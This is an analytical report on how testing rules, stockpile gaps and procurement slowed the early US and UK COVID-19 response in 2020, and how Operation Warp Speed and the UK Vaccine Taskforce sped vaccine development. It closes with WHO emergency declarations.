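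## How testing and purchasing rules slowed the response in early 2020

Britain's 2026 strategy leaves ministers to decide how early to use their tests and contact tracers. In February 2020 American officials barely had that choice, because very few laboratories outside the CDC had a working test they could legally use on patients. Masks soon became scarce, and hospitals feared running out of ventilators. Rules caused part of the trouble. The rest came from a contaminated test, a decade of small budgets and a worldwide rush for the same goods, which looser rules could not have fixed.

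### Why the emergency made testing rules stricter

An American laboratory can buy a test kit from a manufacturer or develop its own test and run it in-house. The FDA has long claimed authority over both. Sarata (2021) explains in *Early Development and Regulation of Diagnostic Testing for COVID-19* that the agency normally enforces its rules only for kits. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services certifies the laboratories themselves.

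The emergency changed this in four steps:

1. On 4 February 2020 the health secretary declared that circumstances justified emergency use authorizations (EUAs) for COVID-19 tests. This was separate from the public health emergency he had declared on 31 January.
2. The FDA could now authorise tests on weaker evidence. Developers normally have to give reasonable assurance that a product is safe and effective. For an EUA they must show that it may be effective, that its benefits outweigh its risks and that no adequate approved alternative is available.
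3. For manufacturers of kits, this was a short cut. For laboratories with in-house tests, which usually go into use without any FDA review, it was an extra hurdle, because the agency required an EUA for every test for the emergency pathogen.
4. Until 29 February the FDA had authorised only the CDC's test, so other laboratories could not lawfully use their own on patients.

The health department (HHS) later wrote in its *FAQs on Laboratory Developed Tests (LDT)* (2020) that the review requirement for in-house tests had almost never been enforced except during public health emergencies.

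The FDA had a reason to be stricter about tests in an epidemic. A false negative on a cancer test harms one patient, while a person with a false negative for an infectious disease may infect others. This reasoning is valid but incomplete, because infected people who cannot get a test at all may also infect others.

Even the weaker standard was hard to meet. To show that a test works, a developer has to run it on samples known to contain the virus, and in February hardly anyone in the United States had any. In a survey reported in the HHS Office of Inspector General's *FDA Repeatedly Adapted Emergency Use Authorization Policies To Address the Need* (2022), 173 of the 226 developers who had looked for such material found it at least somewhat challenging to get. Until February, the FDA also required paper applications. Most of the delay came while laboratories were trying to complete their applications.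 The FDA replied to its critics that it had authorised the first two tests within 24 hours of receiving a complete application, but that figure excludes the time laboratories spent preparing one.

### The CDC's faulty kits

The CDC usually develops the first American test for a new disease. On a call on 15 January, one of its leading scientists told state and local officials that a test was coming but that they might not need it "unless the scope gets much larger than we anticipate," according to an email summary reported by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2020).

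The CDC had given the job of making its first COVID-19 test kits to a research laboratory with two or three scientists and a yearly budget of $200,000 to $300,000. The laboratory had no written procedures for making kits. Its lead scientist asked for about 20 experienced people and got about 13, some of them part-time, according to the HHS Office of Inspector General's *CDC's Internal Control Weaknesses Led to Its Initial COVID-19 Test Kit Failure* (2023).

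A second CDC laboratory made the chemical components of the test. It would normally have refused to make viral material in the same space at the same time, because a trace of the material could contaminate the components. But the team needed viral material to check the test, and outside manufacturers could not start for at least two weeks, so the laboratory agreed to make both and took precautions. Staff then worked from about four versions of the quality control procedures, and the CDC shipped the kits before it had finished checking them.

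| Date in 2020 | Event |
|---|---|
| 4 February | FDA authorises the CDC's test, a day after the complete application |
| 10 February | CDC tells the FDA that ten public health laboratories have problems with one component |
| 12 February | The number reaches 26 |
| 21 February | CDC tells the FDA that only seven public health laboratories are using the test |
| 24 February | The public health laboratories' association asks the FDA to let its members use their own tests |
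| 26 February | FDA lets laboratories leave out the faulty component |
| 28 February | CDC has distributed working kits |
| 29 February | FDA authorises New York State's test and relaxes its policy for certified laboratories |

The CDC's test could work without the component that failed most often. The CDC had included it to detect SARS-like coronaviruses in general, in case the new virus mutated. An FDA official who inspected the CDC's laboratories blamed contamination during manufacturing and judged the design sound. CDC scientists concluded in December 2021 that a design flaw might also have contributed.

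The failure of the CDC's first batch of test kits was so damaging because no other test was authorised and nobody had planned for a gap. The CDC still had working kits within two months of the genome's publication, which was fast by its own past standards. The FDA dealt with test developers, not with the laboratories that used their tests, so for most of February it assumed that dozens of laboratories were testing, until it learned otherwise from the news.

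The FDA's rule stopped some laboratories from testing, while others never applied. The AACC, an association of clinical chemists, complained to the FDA that the rule was "significantly thwarting" laboratories' ability to test. But Joshua Sharfstein, a former deputy commissioner of the FDA, told POGO, a watchdog group, that few state laboratories had applied in February, perhaps because they were waiting for the CDC to fix its kits. The inspector general found that many laboratories did not know they could apply. A relaxed policy on 10 February would have immediately helped the laboratories held back by the rule, and would probably have alerted the others to the option of developing their own tests.

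Nineteen days passed between the first reports of failure and the new policy. In that time, an unchecked outbreak grows about ninefold if it doubles every six days, or about eightyfold if it doubles every three. With more tests, officials would have seen this growth, though the tests alone would not have stopped it.

### The Seattle Flu Study

Helen Chu, an infectious disease specialist in Seattle, and her colleagues had been collecting nasal swabs from people with flu-like symptoms for months before the first confirmed US case appeared in their area. The account of what followed comes mainly from *It's just everywhere already*, the Las Vegas Sun's reprint of a New York Times article based on interviews and emails.

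Chu and the state epidemiologist repeatedly asked for permission to test the swabs for the coronavirus. A CDC official referred them to the FDA. The FDA could not approve the test because the study's research laboratories were not certified for work on patients. Getting certified could take months. The participants had also not explicitly agreed to this use of their samples.

On 25 February the researchers began testing without approval. They soon found the virus in a teenager who had not travelled and had no link to a known case. They told local health officials, and the state laboratory confirmed the result the next morning. Later that day federal officials told the researchers to stop. The next day they allowed the researchers to test future samples but not the thousands already in storage. The university's ethics board decided on 2 March that it would be unethical not to test and report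 results. A week later, state regulators enforcing the certification rules stopped the work again.

The teenager probably would not have been tested even if the CDC's kit had worked, because the CDC's first testing criteria required a fever, respiratory symptoms and travel from Wuhan. The criteria were so narrow that the first confirmed US patient, who had been to Wuhan, did not meet them.

The discovery changed policy quickly. *Cryptic transmission of SARS-CoV-2 in Washington state* reports that the researchers shared the virus's genetic sequence with health agencies on 29 February. Washington State officials then introduced social distancing, and the testing criteria shifted towards people with no travel history. The team later found infections in stored samples from as early as 20 February, a week before officials knew the virus was spreading locally. If the team had been allowed to test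 in early February, Seattle might have had at least another week to respond.

The officials who refused had some grounds for doing so. People who give a swab to a flu study have not agreed to let the government learn that they carry a dangerous virus, and an uncertified laboratory may report wrong results. *Research ethics in a pandemic* treats the dispute as a hard case about where research ends and public health work begins. It was hard to resolve because different bodies handled consent, certification and test authorization, and no official could settle all three. In late March the researchers joined local health officials in a new testing programme. It tested more than 12,000 people before it too had to pause because it lacked a federal authorization, KUOW reported.

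### What changed on 29 February

Under the new policy, a laboratory certified for complex tests could check its own test, notify the FDA and start using it on patients immediately. It then had 15 business days to apply for an emergency use authorization. The FDA also required fewer patient samples as evidence and let laboratories use more artificial ones, made by adding viral material to human specimens. The policy did not help the Seattle researchers because their laboratories still lacked certification.

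Seven laboratories had notified the FDA by the end of the first week, 65 by late March and 245 by 11 May. Two of the country's largest laboratory companies, Quest and LabCorp, started testing almost immediately. The FDA had also encouraged the CDC to let contractors make CDC test kits and to let any laboratory use them. On 4 March, FDA commissioner Hahn (2020) said that one contractor was aiming for 2,500 kits by the end of the week, enough for about 1.25 million tests.

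By then laboratories were running short of swabs and chemicals, which the national stockpile did not hold. The FDA helped arrange military flights to bring swabs from northern Italy. It also wrote to more than 1,000 manufacturers about shortages and heard back from about a third. Changing the policy took a day, but it could not fix the shortages.

### Masks that hospitals could not easily buy

An N95 respirator fits tightly to the face and filters out at least 95 per cent of airborne particles. In the United States, a federal workplace safety institute certifies every model. Respirators sold to hospitals as medical devices also needed FDA clearance, which covers properties such as resistance to blood splashes. Most American N95s went to builders and factory workers and lacked that clearance, although they filtered air to the same standard.

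Manufacturers had a second reason not to sell industrial respirators to hospitals. A nurse who caught COVID-19 while wearing one might sue the company. A 2005 law, the PREP Act, protects makers of medical countermeasures from most such lawsuits in an emergency, but it did not clearly cover respirators designed for industrial work such as sanding drywall.

The FDA dealt with the first obstacle on 2 March by authorising industrial N95s for health workers. Congress dealt with the second on 18 March, just over eight weeks after the first confirmed US case, by adding the masks to the liability law. Neither step required new science, and lawyers could have drafted both after the 2009 influenza pandemic, when hospitals also ran short of respirators. The changes let hospitals compete for masks that other workers would have worn, but did not add to the total supply.

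### Why the stockpile was nearly empty

By 2020 the Strategic National Stockpile had not replaced the N95s it gave out in 2009. Congress gave it roughly half a billion dollars a year, and from 2011 legal caps limited federal spending in general. Its managers spent much of the money on products such as anthrax vaccine and smallpox drugs, which nobody would make without government purchases because they have hardly any other buyers. Masks were routinely available from ordinary distributors.

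This was a defensible way to spend a small budget. It would have worked in a local disaster, when masks can come from elsewhere, but it failed when every country wanted masks at once. In early March 2020 the stockpile held about 12 million usable N95s, less than 1 per cent of the estimated need in a severe influenza outbreak.

The government had recognised the problem with ventilators and tried to solve it. Hospital ventilators often cost more than $10,000, so in 2010 the federal agency that funds medical countermeasures hired Newport, a small Californian company, to design one for under $3,000. The government hoped to buy up to 40,000. Newport delivered prototypes in 2011, but in 2012 it was bought by Covidien, a much larger ventilator manufacturer. Covidien asked for more money and a higher price, then withdrew in 2014 because the project was not profitable enough. Some officials and competitors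 suspected that Covidien had bought Newport to protect its own more expensive machines, but Covidien denied this.

The agency then hired Philips. The FDA cleared the new ventilator design in 2019, and the government ordered 10,000 at about $3,300 each. Philips had delivered none of them when the pandemic began. In April 2020 the health department agreed to pay Philips about $15,000 each for 43,000 ventilators of a similar type.

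The government had a plan for ventilators, money for it and a working prototype, but after ten years it still had no machines. Its mistake was to depend on one supplier at a time, with no claim on the design if the supplier lost interest. The lack of ventilators did less harm than many people feared in March 2020, and less than the lack of masks. Doctors learned to manage more patients without ventilators, and by the autumn the government had so many that it was cancelling orders, including part of its order with Philips.

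### The Defense Production Act

Participants in Crimson Contagion had been unsure whether the Defense Production Act applied to a pandemic. A 2012 executive order had already delegated the act's priority powers over health resources to the health secretary, so lawyers could have answered much of the question in a short memo. On 18 March 2020 the president issued an order that explicitly applied those powers to masks and ventilators, but he said he would use them only in the worst case.

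President Trump first used his Defense Production Act powers against a particular company on 27 March 2020, when he told the health secretary to require General Motors to accept orders for ventilators. On 2 April he issued similar orders to help six ventilator manufacturers get parts and to obtain N95 masks from 3M. General Motors signed a contract on 8 April to deliver 30,000 ventilators by the end of August.

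It is hard to tell how much the Defense Production Act order to General Motors added, since the company was already preparing to build ventilators with a smaller firm. Giving government orders priority works quickly when a factory already makes the product, but if the factory has to retool, most of the wait is for machinery and parts. Using the act in early February would have given the government an earlier claim on American mask production, while it could still get ahead of other buyers. It could not have supplied General Motors' ventilators in time for the first wave.

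### Britain's emergency purchasing

British ministers faced the same worldwide shortage. The UK's governments spent about £42.3 billion on protective equipment, ventilators and tests between January 2020 and June 2022, according to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 5 ‘In Brief’ summary* (2026). About £15 billion of this went on protective equipment, and almost £10 billion of that was wasted.

British procurement law already let officials award contracts without competition in cases of extreme urgency, but they had no good way to use that freedom. The Inquiry reported on 14 July 2026 that plans for emergency buying were inadequate and that nobody had stress-tested them in an exercise. Buyers could not easily find out what hospitals had in stock or how fast they were using it. Too few officials knew the market for medical equipment, and too many of the suppliers were in China.

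More than 15,000 companies offered to sell protective equipment. To sort the offers, officials set up a High Priority Lane for those that came through ministers, members of parliament and senior officials. Government auditors reported in November 2020 that about one in ten suppliers in this lane had won a contract, compared with fewer than one in a hundred of the others. The High Court ruled in 2022 that the lane was unlawful. The Inquiry found the lane unfair and said the government should never repeat it, but attributed it to "a fundamental lack of readiness rather than ill-intention". The Inquiry is withholding a chapter on one supplier, PPE Medpro, until criminal proceedings end.

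Officials needed a way to choose among thousands of offers. They could have ranked them by whether the product met the standard, how much the supplier could deliver and when. But they had no form for collecting this information, and whether a supplier knew a minister was a quick but poor substitute for it.

Some of the waste was reasonable as insurance. In April 2020 nobody knew how long the shortage would last, and running out of gowns could lead to deaths, while buying too many would only waste money. That was a good reason to buy more than the expected need, but not to buy substandard equipment, which the Inquiry says put health and care workers at risk, or to buy without knowing what was already in the warehouse.

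### What the loosened American rules let through

The FDA was more permissive with antibody tests than with tests for current infection. Antibody tests detect past infection, and the agency expected scientists to use them mainly for research. From 16 March, manufacturers could sell them without an emergency use authorization if they checked the tests themselves, notified the FDA and labelled them properly. By the end of April, 164 commercial antibody tests were on the market. Some performed badly, and some sellers falsely claimed that their tests could diagnose COVID-19 or had FDA approval.

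On 4 May the FDA began requiring commercial manufacturers to apply for authorization of their antibody tests. By November it had removed 167 tests from its list of those allowed on the market. A federal cancer laboratory checked many of the tests independently, and about two-thirds of the applications it evaluated lacked adequate performance data. FDA officials later called the March policy "flawed".

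The tests allowed under the policy of 29 February had problems too. Of the first seven laboratories to notify the FDA, all in the first week, one withdrew its test because of contamination, and three others had tests with design or validation problems. A later FDA analysis of 125 in-house tests found such problems in 82. Not all of these tests necessarily gave wrong results, and the HHS Office of Inspector General could not say how the policy had affected public health. Most cities were probably still better off with imperfect tests in March than they had been with almost none in February. The case for allowing imperfect antibody tests is much weaker, because no patient's immediate treatment depended on them.

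The FDA made similar mistakes with other products. In early April it authorised respirators from dozens of Chinese manufacturers, then withdrew most of them in May after government tests found that many filtered poorly. On 28 March it authorised hydroxychloroquine, a malaria drug that the president had promoted, for some hospital patients with COVID-19. There was little evidence that the drug worked, but the legal standard required only that it might. In June a large British trial found that it did not reduce deaths, and the FDA revoked the authorisation on 15 June. The trial had randomly assigned patients to receive the drug or usual care, so doctors could compare the two groups to see whether the drug worked. Patients who received it under the authorisation outside a trial took the same risks, including heart rhythm problems, but their treatment produced much less useful evidence.

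### Waiving a rule and writing an emergency rule

When officials waive a rule during a crisis, they usually remove the protection it provided along with the delay it caused. An emergency rule written beforehand can replace a slow safeguard with a faster one. South Korea, for example, created an emergency approval procedure for tests after its MERS outbreak and used it in early February 2020.

Writing emergency rules in advance guarantees little. The US emergency use authorization (EUA) law dates from 2004, and Britain's power to make urgent purchases was also in place before 2020. The EUA law worked well for test kits but lengthened the wait for tests that laboratories developed in-house. Crimson Contagion did not reveal this delay because it was an influenza exercise. Emergency rules also need procedures and trained staff, and people have to try them out on an unfamiliar threat.

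The inspector general proposed that the FDA prepare or explore several measures in advance: application templates for likely types of pathogen, standby contracts with several manufacturers, a central programme to check all new tests, and a list of certified laboratories that could use their own tests without an EUA. The FDA agreed with all the recommendations. The templates would take little effort to prepare and are clearly useful, since developers in 2020 had to follow one that the agency revised six times by the end of May.

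Exempting certified laboratories carries risk, because about two-thirds of the 125 in-house tests had problems even though the laboratories behind them were already supposed to be certified for complex work. The exemption would be safer if a government laboratory also sent every new developer the same coded samples and published the results. Laboratories would then not have to find their own virus samples, a search that delayed many applications in February 2020.

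The rules on in-house tests have changed several times since. In August 2020, according to the law firm Maynard Nexsen, the health department barred the FDA from requiring review of these tests, even during the pandemic, but it later withdrew that policy. In 2024 the FDA issued a rule to bring them under regular review. A federal court in Texas struck the rule down in March 2025, holding that in-house tests are not medical devices, and the agency formally withdrew it that September. Under that ruling, laboratories could probably start testing in the next outbreak without waiting for the FDA, but the agency would have less power to find and correct faulty tests.

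## Operation Warp Speed and the research that preceded it

American officials did far better with vaccines than with tests or masks. According to GAO's *Operation Warp Speed* (2021), the FDA authorised two COVID-19 vaccines less than a year after scientists sequenced the virus, considerably faster than any previous vaccine in the United States. Officials improvised the organisation of the federal programme of that name, which paid for much of the work, but the vaccines depended on research that had begun decades earlier. The programme's success therefore does not prove that improvisation works better than planning.

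| Date in 2020 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 January | Scientists publish the virus's genome |
| 16 March | First volunteer receives Moderna's vaccine |
| 15 May | US government announces Operation Warp Speed |
| 27 July | Moderna and Pfizer begin large phase 3 trials, which test whether a vaccine prevents disease |
| 9 and 16 November | Pfizer, then Moderna, reports strong early results |
| 11 December | FDA authorises Pfizer's vaccine, 335 days after the genome |
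| 14 December | Vaccinations begin in the United States |
| 18 December | FDA authorises Moderna's vaccine |

### How the programme worked

Operation Warp Speed was a partnership between HHS and the Defense Department. Moncef Slaoui, a former head of vaccines at the drug company GSK, was its chief adviser, and Army general Gustave Perna ran its operations. HHS could not assign tasks to other departments, and the partnership overcame this limit. The Defense Department awarded contracts on behalf of HHS, and the Army Corps of Engineers oversaw construction at vaccine factories. The State Department sped up visas for foreign technicians. Officials used the Defense Production Act to give 18 supply contracts priority over other customers' orders.

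Operation Warp Speed aimed to produce 300 million vaccine doses, with the first available by January 2021. To qualify, a vaccine needed good early data, a realistic chance of entering phase 3 between July and November 2020, and a manufacturing process that could reliably produce more than 100 million doses by mid-2021.

A vaccine company normally finishes one stage of development before paying for the next, partly because the later stages cost the most and the vaccine may still fail. Under Operation Warp Speed, companies overlapped the stages. Some ran animal studies alongside human trials or combined trial phases, and five of the six companies had started commercial-scale manufacturing by January 2021, mostly before they knew whether their vaccines worked. If a vaccine failed, its doses would be worthless, and in several cases the government had agreed to cover the loss.

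The companies still collected safety and antibody data from small groups before starting large trials. Pfizer and Moderna also monitored participants for about two months after the second dose before the FDA authorised their vaccines. Most of the extra risk was therefore financial.

According to GAO's *COVID-19* (2021), government awards to companies from March to June 2020 mostly funded development, and later ones mostly funded manufacturing or bought doses in advance. Pfizer took no federal money for development. In July it signed a $1.95 billion contract for 100 million doses, under which the government would pay only for doses that the FDA had authorised and Pfizer had delivered.

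The two departments had committed about $13 billion by the end of 2020 and at least $20 billion by mid-March 2021. The larger figure is about 1 per cent of the $2 trillion relief law Congress passed in March 2020. Because each extra month of the pandemic was so expensive, it was reasonable to pay for some useless doses to get a vaccine earlier.

It is harder to say how much sooner the vaccines arrived because of the programme. Pfizer was first, and it developed its vaccine without federal money. Britain authorised the Pfizer vaccine on 2 December, nine days before the United States did. Regulators would probably have authorised a vaccine by the end of 2020 even without the programme. The programme most clearly helped Moderna, which depended heavily on federal funding, and increased the number of doses available in the first half of 2021.

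### Why the government backed six vaccines

The six vaccines used three technologies, with two companies working on each:

- Moderna and Pfizer, with its German partner BioNTech, used messenger RNA (mRNA), a molecule that carries instructions for making a protein. The recipient's cells make the spike protein found on the surface of the virus, and the immune system then produces antibodies against it.
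- Janssen and AstraZeneca put the instructions for the spike into an adenovirus, a type of cold virus that they had altered so it could not reproduce.
- Novavax and a partnership between Sanofi and GSK injected the spike protein itself, with an ingredient to strengthen the immune response.

Hepatitis B vaccines already used the protein method. No vaccine licensed in the United States had used either of the other two.

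A simple calculation shows the value of backing several candidates. Suppose each vaccine has a 30 per cent chance of working, and one vaccine's failure makes no other failure more likely. Then:

chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − 0.3)^6 = 88 per cent

In reality, vaccines that use the same technology may fail for the same reason. Suppose each technology has a 50 per cent chance of being usable, and a vaccine based on a usable technology has a 60 per cent chance of working. Each vaccine's overall chance is still 30 per cent, but the chance of at least one success now depends on how the government divides its investments among the technologies.

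| Six vaccines, each with a 30 per cent chance | Chance that at least one works |
|---|---|
| All failures independent | 88 per cent |
| Two vaccines on each of three technologies | 80 per cent |
| All six on one technology | 50 per cent |

The probabilities are illustrative. The six vaccines could share a weakness despite their variety, because all of them relied on an immune response to the spike protein. If there had been a 20 per cent chance that the spike was the wrong target, no number of spike vaccines could have raised the chance of success above 80 per cent.

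The results fell into groups by technology. Both mRNA vaccines were about 95 per cent effective in their trials. Both adenovirus vaccines caused a rare clotting disorder. The FDA restricted Janssen's for this reason in 2022, and it never authorized AstraZeneca's. Both protein vaccines were late. Sanofi and GSK had to reformulate theirs after a weak response in older adults, and the FDA did not authorize Novavax's until July 2022. A government that had backed only protein vaccines, the proven technology, would have waited 19 months longer for its first vaccine.

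The two adenovirus vaccines also shared a risk because the contractor Emergent BioSolutions made material for both at one plant in Baltimore. In early 2021, material from the other vaccine contaminated Janssen's, ruining enough for up to 15 million doses. HHS had chosen Emergent in 2012 to provide reserve manufacturing capacity for emergencies, so the failure occurred in a part of the government's own preparations.

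### What scientists had ready in January 2020

Researchers had worked on mRNA since the 1990s. One early obstacle was that the body treated injected mRNA as a sign of infection. In 2005 Katalin Karikó and Drew Weissman at the University of Pennsylvania showed that altering one of the mRNA's building blocks greatly reduced this reaction. Other scientists developed the tiny fat particles that carry fragile genetic material into cells, and a drug that used them reached the American market in 2018.

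The Defense Department's research agency, DARPA, awarded Moderna up to $25 million in 2013, before the company had tested any product in people. DARPA wanted a quick way to protect soldiers from unfamiliar diseases. Hussain Lalani and colleagues estimated in the BMJ in 2023 that the US government had spent about $337 million before the pandemic on research that contributed to the mRNA vaccines. By March 2022, its total spending on the vaccines had reached nearly $32 billion, mostly to buy doses. The early research made up about 1 percent of that total, although the estimate covers only research that Lalani's team could link directly to these vaccines.

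Work on MERS supplied another essential component, a way to stabilise the spike protein. The spike changes shape when a coronavirus enters a cell, and the best antibodies recognise the shape it has beforehand. In 2017 Barney Graham at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), Jason McLellan, then at Dartmouth, and their colleagues published a method for holding the MERS spike in that earlier shape with two small substitutions. In January 2020 scientists made the equivalent changes to the new virus's spike, and all the companies in the portfolio except AstraZeneca used this kind of stabilised spike.

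NIH and Moderna were already collaborating on a MERS vaccine and planning a rehearsal with Nipah virus to see how quickly they could get from a genetic sequence to a human trial. They settled the design of their COVID-19 vaccine by 13 January, two days after the virus's genome was published.

Trial sites also existed before the pandemic. In July 2020 NIH combined four clinical trial networks, most of them built for HIV research, into one network for COVID-19. It helped run trials for most of the Warp Speed portfolio, though Pfizer organised its own.

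These preparations suited SARS-CoV-2 unusually well. Scientists studying SARS and MERS had already identified the spike protein as a vaccine target, and targeting that protein alone was enough to produce strong protection. HIV still has no licensed vaccine after four decades of research and much more spending. A programme with the same command structure and budget as Warp Speed could fail completely against a pathogen for which nobody has identified a good target.

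### Did any plan foresee the programme?

American planners had long wanted to be able to produce vaccines quickly. Federal influenza plans from the mid-2000s aimed to produce enough vaccine for the whole population within six months of a pandemic's start. The 2016 White House playbook told officials to assess whether they needed to develop or buy countermeasures. In 2018, the organisers of Clade X called for the ability to make new vaccines within months. HHS led a standing committee on medical countermeasures that included the Defense Department.

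None of these plans appears to have described a joint command with billions of dollars to spend on several unproven vaccines at once. Influenza planners had less need for one because manufacturers already made influenza vaccines every year and only had to adapt them to a new strain. Officials at HHS and the FDA worked out the idea for Operation Warp Speed in April 2020, when the epidemic was already severe.

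The emergency manager Thomas Russo argues in Domestic Preparedness that the government had to invent a new structure despite two decades of pandemic planning and more than $21.2 billion spent on preparedness. He wants Congress to establish a permanent one. His criticism is fair on organisation, but he also counts the lack of a ready vaccine as a failure of preparedness, even though nobody could have stockpiled a vaccine against an unknown virus. The empty White House pandemic office also shows that a structure created by law can lack staff.

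A funded plan already in place could have saved some of the 125 days between the genome's publication and the programme's announcement. HHS had started funding individual companies in March, and Moderna's first trial was already under way, so the vaccines might not have been authorised much earlier. Manufacturing would probably have gained more. Representatives of one vaccine factory told GAO that they had waited four to 12 weeks for items that suppliers could normally ship within a week. If other factories had similar delays, earlier orders could have given companies more doses to deliver in December.

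### The slow start to vaccination

Officials had said in the autumn that they expected to vaccinate 20 million Americans by the end of December. By the morning of 30 December, the CDC had recorded about 2.8 million first doses.

The government had distributed only 12.4 million doses, so even if vaccinators had given every one, the country would have missed the target by more than seven million people. Vaccinators had also recorded using less than a quarter of the doses they had. That problem was somewhat smaller than it looked, because reports reached the CDC days late and some doses were set aside for nursing homes.

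Money for vaccination came late. State health officials asked Congress in October for $8.4 billion to administer the vaccines, but by mid-December the federal government had provided only about $340 million. The main funding, about $8.75 billion, became law on 27 December, almost two weeks after the first injections. The Crimson Contagion exercise had already led to a warning that an emergency request to Congress could take two months.

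States also lacked the information they needed to plan clinics. Health officials and providers told GAO that states often did not know how many doses they would receive or when. In December Perna publicly apologised to governors after several learned that their next deliveries would be smaller than expected. GAO had recommended in September that HHS, with the Defense Department's support, set a timetable for a national distribution plan. Russo adds that Tiberius, the new software for managing deliveries, was untested and hard to learn, at a time when health workers were already overwhelmed.

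Pfizer's vaccine made distribution harder because it had to be stored between −80°C and −60°C and lasted only five days in an ordinary refrigerator. Hospitals were giving the first injections over the Christmas holidays, during the worst wave of the pandemic up to that point.

Distribution improved quickly. By 27 March 2021 vaccinators had given 147.8 million of the 180.6 million doses distributed, or 82 per cent. Production took longer to reach the original goal. By the end of January, Pfizer and Moderna had released 63.7 million doses, about a third of the 200 million they had agreed to provide by the end of March. The delay in December and January lasted only weeks, but more than 3,000 Americans a day were dying of COVID-19 in January.

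Operation Warp Speed's managers paid for later stages of vaccine development before earlier ones had finished, but they did not extend this approach to vaccination clinics. Hiring vaccinators and booking sites in October would have carried the same kind of financial risk as making doses before the trial results, and would have cost much less.

### Britain's Vaccine Taskforce

Patrick Vallance, the UK government's chief scientific adviser, proposed a dedicated vaccine team in March 2020. Kate Bingham, the venture capitalist who led it from May, told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2025) that Vallance wanted it separate from the health department. The government put it in the business department. Its first members were civil servants with little expertise in the drug industry, so Vallance added a board of outside advisers. Bingham and her deputy, Clive Dix, then recruited industry specialists to choose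 a portfolio of vaccines.

The UK Vaccine Taskforce also needed a way to spend money quickly. In its December 2020 report, it said its vaccine portfolio would have been "inconceivable" without a ring-fenced budget and a dedicated process for ministerial approval. British buyers of protective equipment also had emergency powers, but they lacked this combination of expertise and clear authority. They also faced a harder market, because thousands of firms offered masks and gowns while only a few dozen had plausible vaccines.

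In the UK, as in the United States, the underlying research began before the pandemic. Adam Ritchie, who worked on the Oxford vaccine, told a UK Parliament committee that his team already had a platform intended for a new, unknown disease. AstraZeneca took over large-scale development in May 2020.

The Inquiry published its report on vaccines and treatments, Module 4, on 16 April 2026. In *Module 4 Chair's Statement*, Hallett calls vaccine development one of the pandemic's success stories. She attributes it to decades of research, existing scientific networks, the taskforce and the government's willingness to fund vaccines that might fail. She cites an estimate that vaccination had saved almost 450,000 lives among people aged 25 or over in England by March 2023. The estimate depends on a model of what would have happened without vaccines, so it is much less certain than a count of deaths.

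Manufacturing was the weak point in Britain as well. Alexandra Jones, the civil servant who first led the taskforce, told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *20 January 2025* (2025) hearing that relying on imports was dangerous because other countries might impose trade barriers or keep supplies for themselves. The government had announced a national vaccine manufacturing centre in 2018, but it was unfinished when the pandemic began. In May 2020 ministers spoke of up to 30 million Oxford doses by September, but about 530,000 were ready when vaccination with them began on 4 January 2021.

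Britain had an advantage in delivering vaccines because the health service already had records of nearly everyone and could invite them in order of risk. Almost 87 per cent of adults in England had received a first dose by July 2021. Uptake was lower in poorer areas and some ethnic minority communities. Hallett also found that the health services had underused pharmacies early on, although The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Use pharmacies earlier in future pandemics, says COVID-19 inquiry* (2026) notes that storage and delivery requirements were partly responsible.

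Hallett warns that vaccines may not work against every pathogen. Britain's RECOVERY trial, which tested existing drugs on hospital patients, found that the cheap steroid dexamethasone reduced deaths. Hallett reports that the drug had saved an estimated 22,000 lives in the UK and a million worldwide by March 2021. Governments that expect to wait years for a vaccine have good reason to keep such a trial ready.

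### What remains of the capability

Both governments dismantled the special structures once the emergency had eased. The Vaccine Taskforce had recommended a permanent National Vaccines Agency as its successor, according to a paper released by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2025). In 2022 the government instead divided the taskforce's work between existing bodies, including the UK Health Security Agency. Jenny Harries, then head of the agency, later told a parliamentary committee that she had not previously seen the taskforce's recommendations, The BMJ reported.

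In December 2024 a House of Lords committee wrote a letter doubting that Britain could repeat its success and calling for a "peacetime vaccines taskforce" (Cozier 2024, *Concerns raised about UK vaccine manufacture capability*). In 2026 Hallett recommended a more modest expert panel to oversee preparations for developing, buying and making vaccines and drugs. Britain now has more manufacturing capacity, including an mRNA plant that Moderna opened in Oxfordshire in 2025 under a ten-year agreement with the government.

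HHS took sole charge of the former Operation Warp Speed at the start of 2022. HSToday reported that GAO was unsure whether HHS was ready to take over the Defense Department's work. The research then lost political support, and in May 2025 HHS cancelled an award of about $590 million to Moderna for mRNA vaccines against pandemic influenza.

On 5 August 2025 HHS announced that it was winding down 22 mRNA vaccine projects worth nearly $500 million. The total included proposals HHS had rejected and contracts it was only reducing, and HHS let some late-stage work finish. Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, argued that mRNA vaccines do not protect effectively against upper respiratory infections and that other technologies were safer.

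Kennedy had a point about infection, because protection against catching COVID-19 faded within months and new variants weakened it further. But protection against severe illness lasted longer and accounted for most of the lives saved. He also left out speed, the main reason to keep mRNA available for a pandemic. Manufacturers usually need about six months to produce influenza vaccine in eggs, and they cannot use that method for every virus.

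In May 2025, HHS committed $500 million to influenza and coronavirus vaccines based on a single older technology, whole inactivated viruses. That technology may prove useful, but relying on it alone would bring back the risk, reduced by the 2020 portfolio, that vaccine candidates all fail for the same reason.

Private companies and other countries still have mRNA factories, so a future American government could buy from them. The bigger loss may be vaccines that have no market until a pandemic starts. In December 2025 the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, an international funder based in Oslo, offered Moderna up to $54 million for a late-stage trial of its pandemic influenza vaccine, less than a tenth of the award HHS had cancelled. A month later Moderna's chief executive, Stéphane Bancel, said the company did not plan to invest in new late-stage vaccine trials because of official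 opposition to vaccines in the United States.

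## Emergency declarations in early 2020 and the reform of international health rules

The WHO and the US health secretary declared emergencies over COVID-19 in January 2020, when countries outside China had confirmed fewer than 100 cases, but most governments did little until March. Operation Warp Speed began in May, three and a half months after the declarations. In 2009, by contrast, a WHO announcement about influenza triggered national plans and vaccine orders on a larger scale than the disease turned out to justify. Governments have revised the international health rules since 2020, but whether the new rules would bring faster action depends on why the January declarations led to so little.

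### How the WHO declares an emergency

Under the International Health Regulations (IHR), a country has 48 hours to assess an urgent health event. It must report the event to the WHO within another 24 hours if the event meets at least two of four criteria: it has a serious impact on public health, is unusual or unexpected, carries a significant risk of international spread, and carries a significant risk of travel or trade restrictions.

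These conditions govern only reporting. Before declaring a public health emergency of international concern (PHEIC), the WHO's director-general must conclude that the event is extraordinary, that its spread endangers other countries, and that it may require a coordinated international response. The affected country can present its views to the emergency committee, whose advice does not bind the director-general. In July 2022 the director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, declared a PHEIC over mpox although nine of the 15 committee members who gave a view opposed it.

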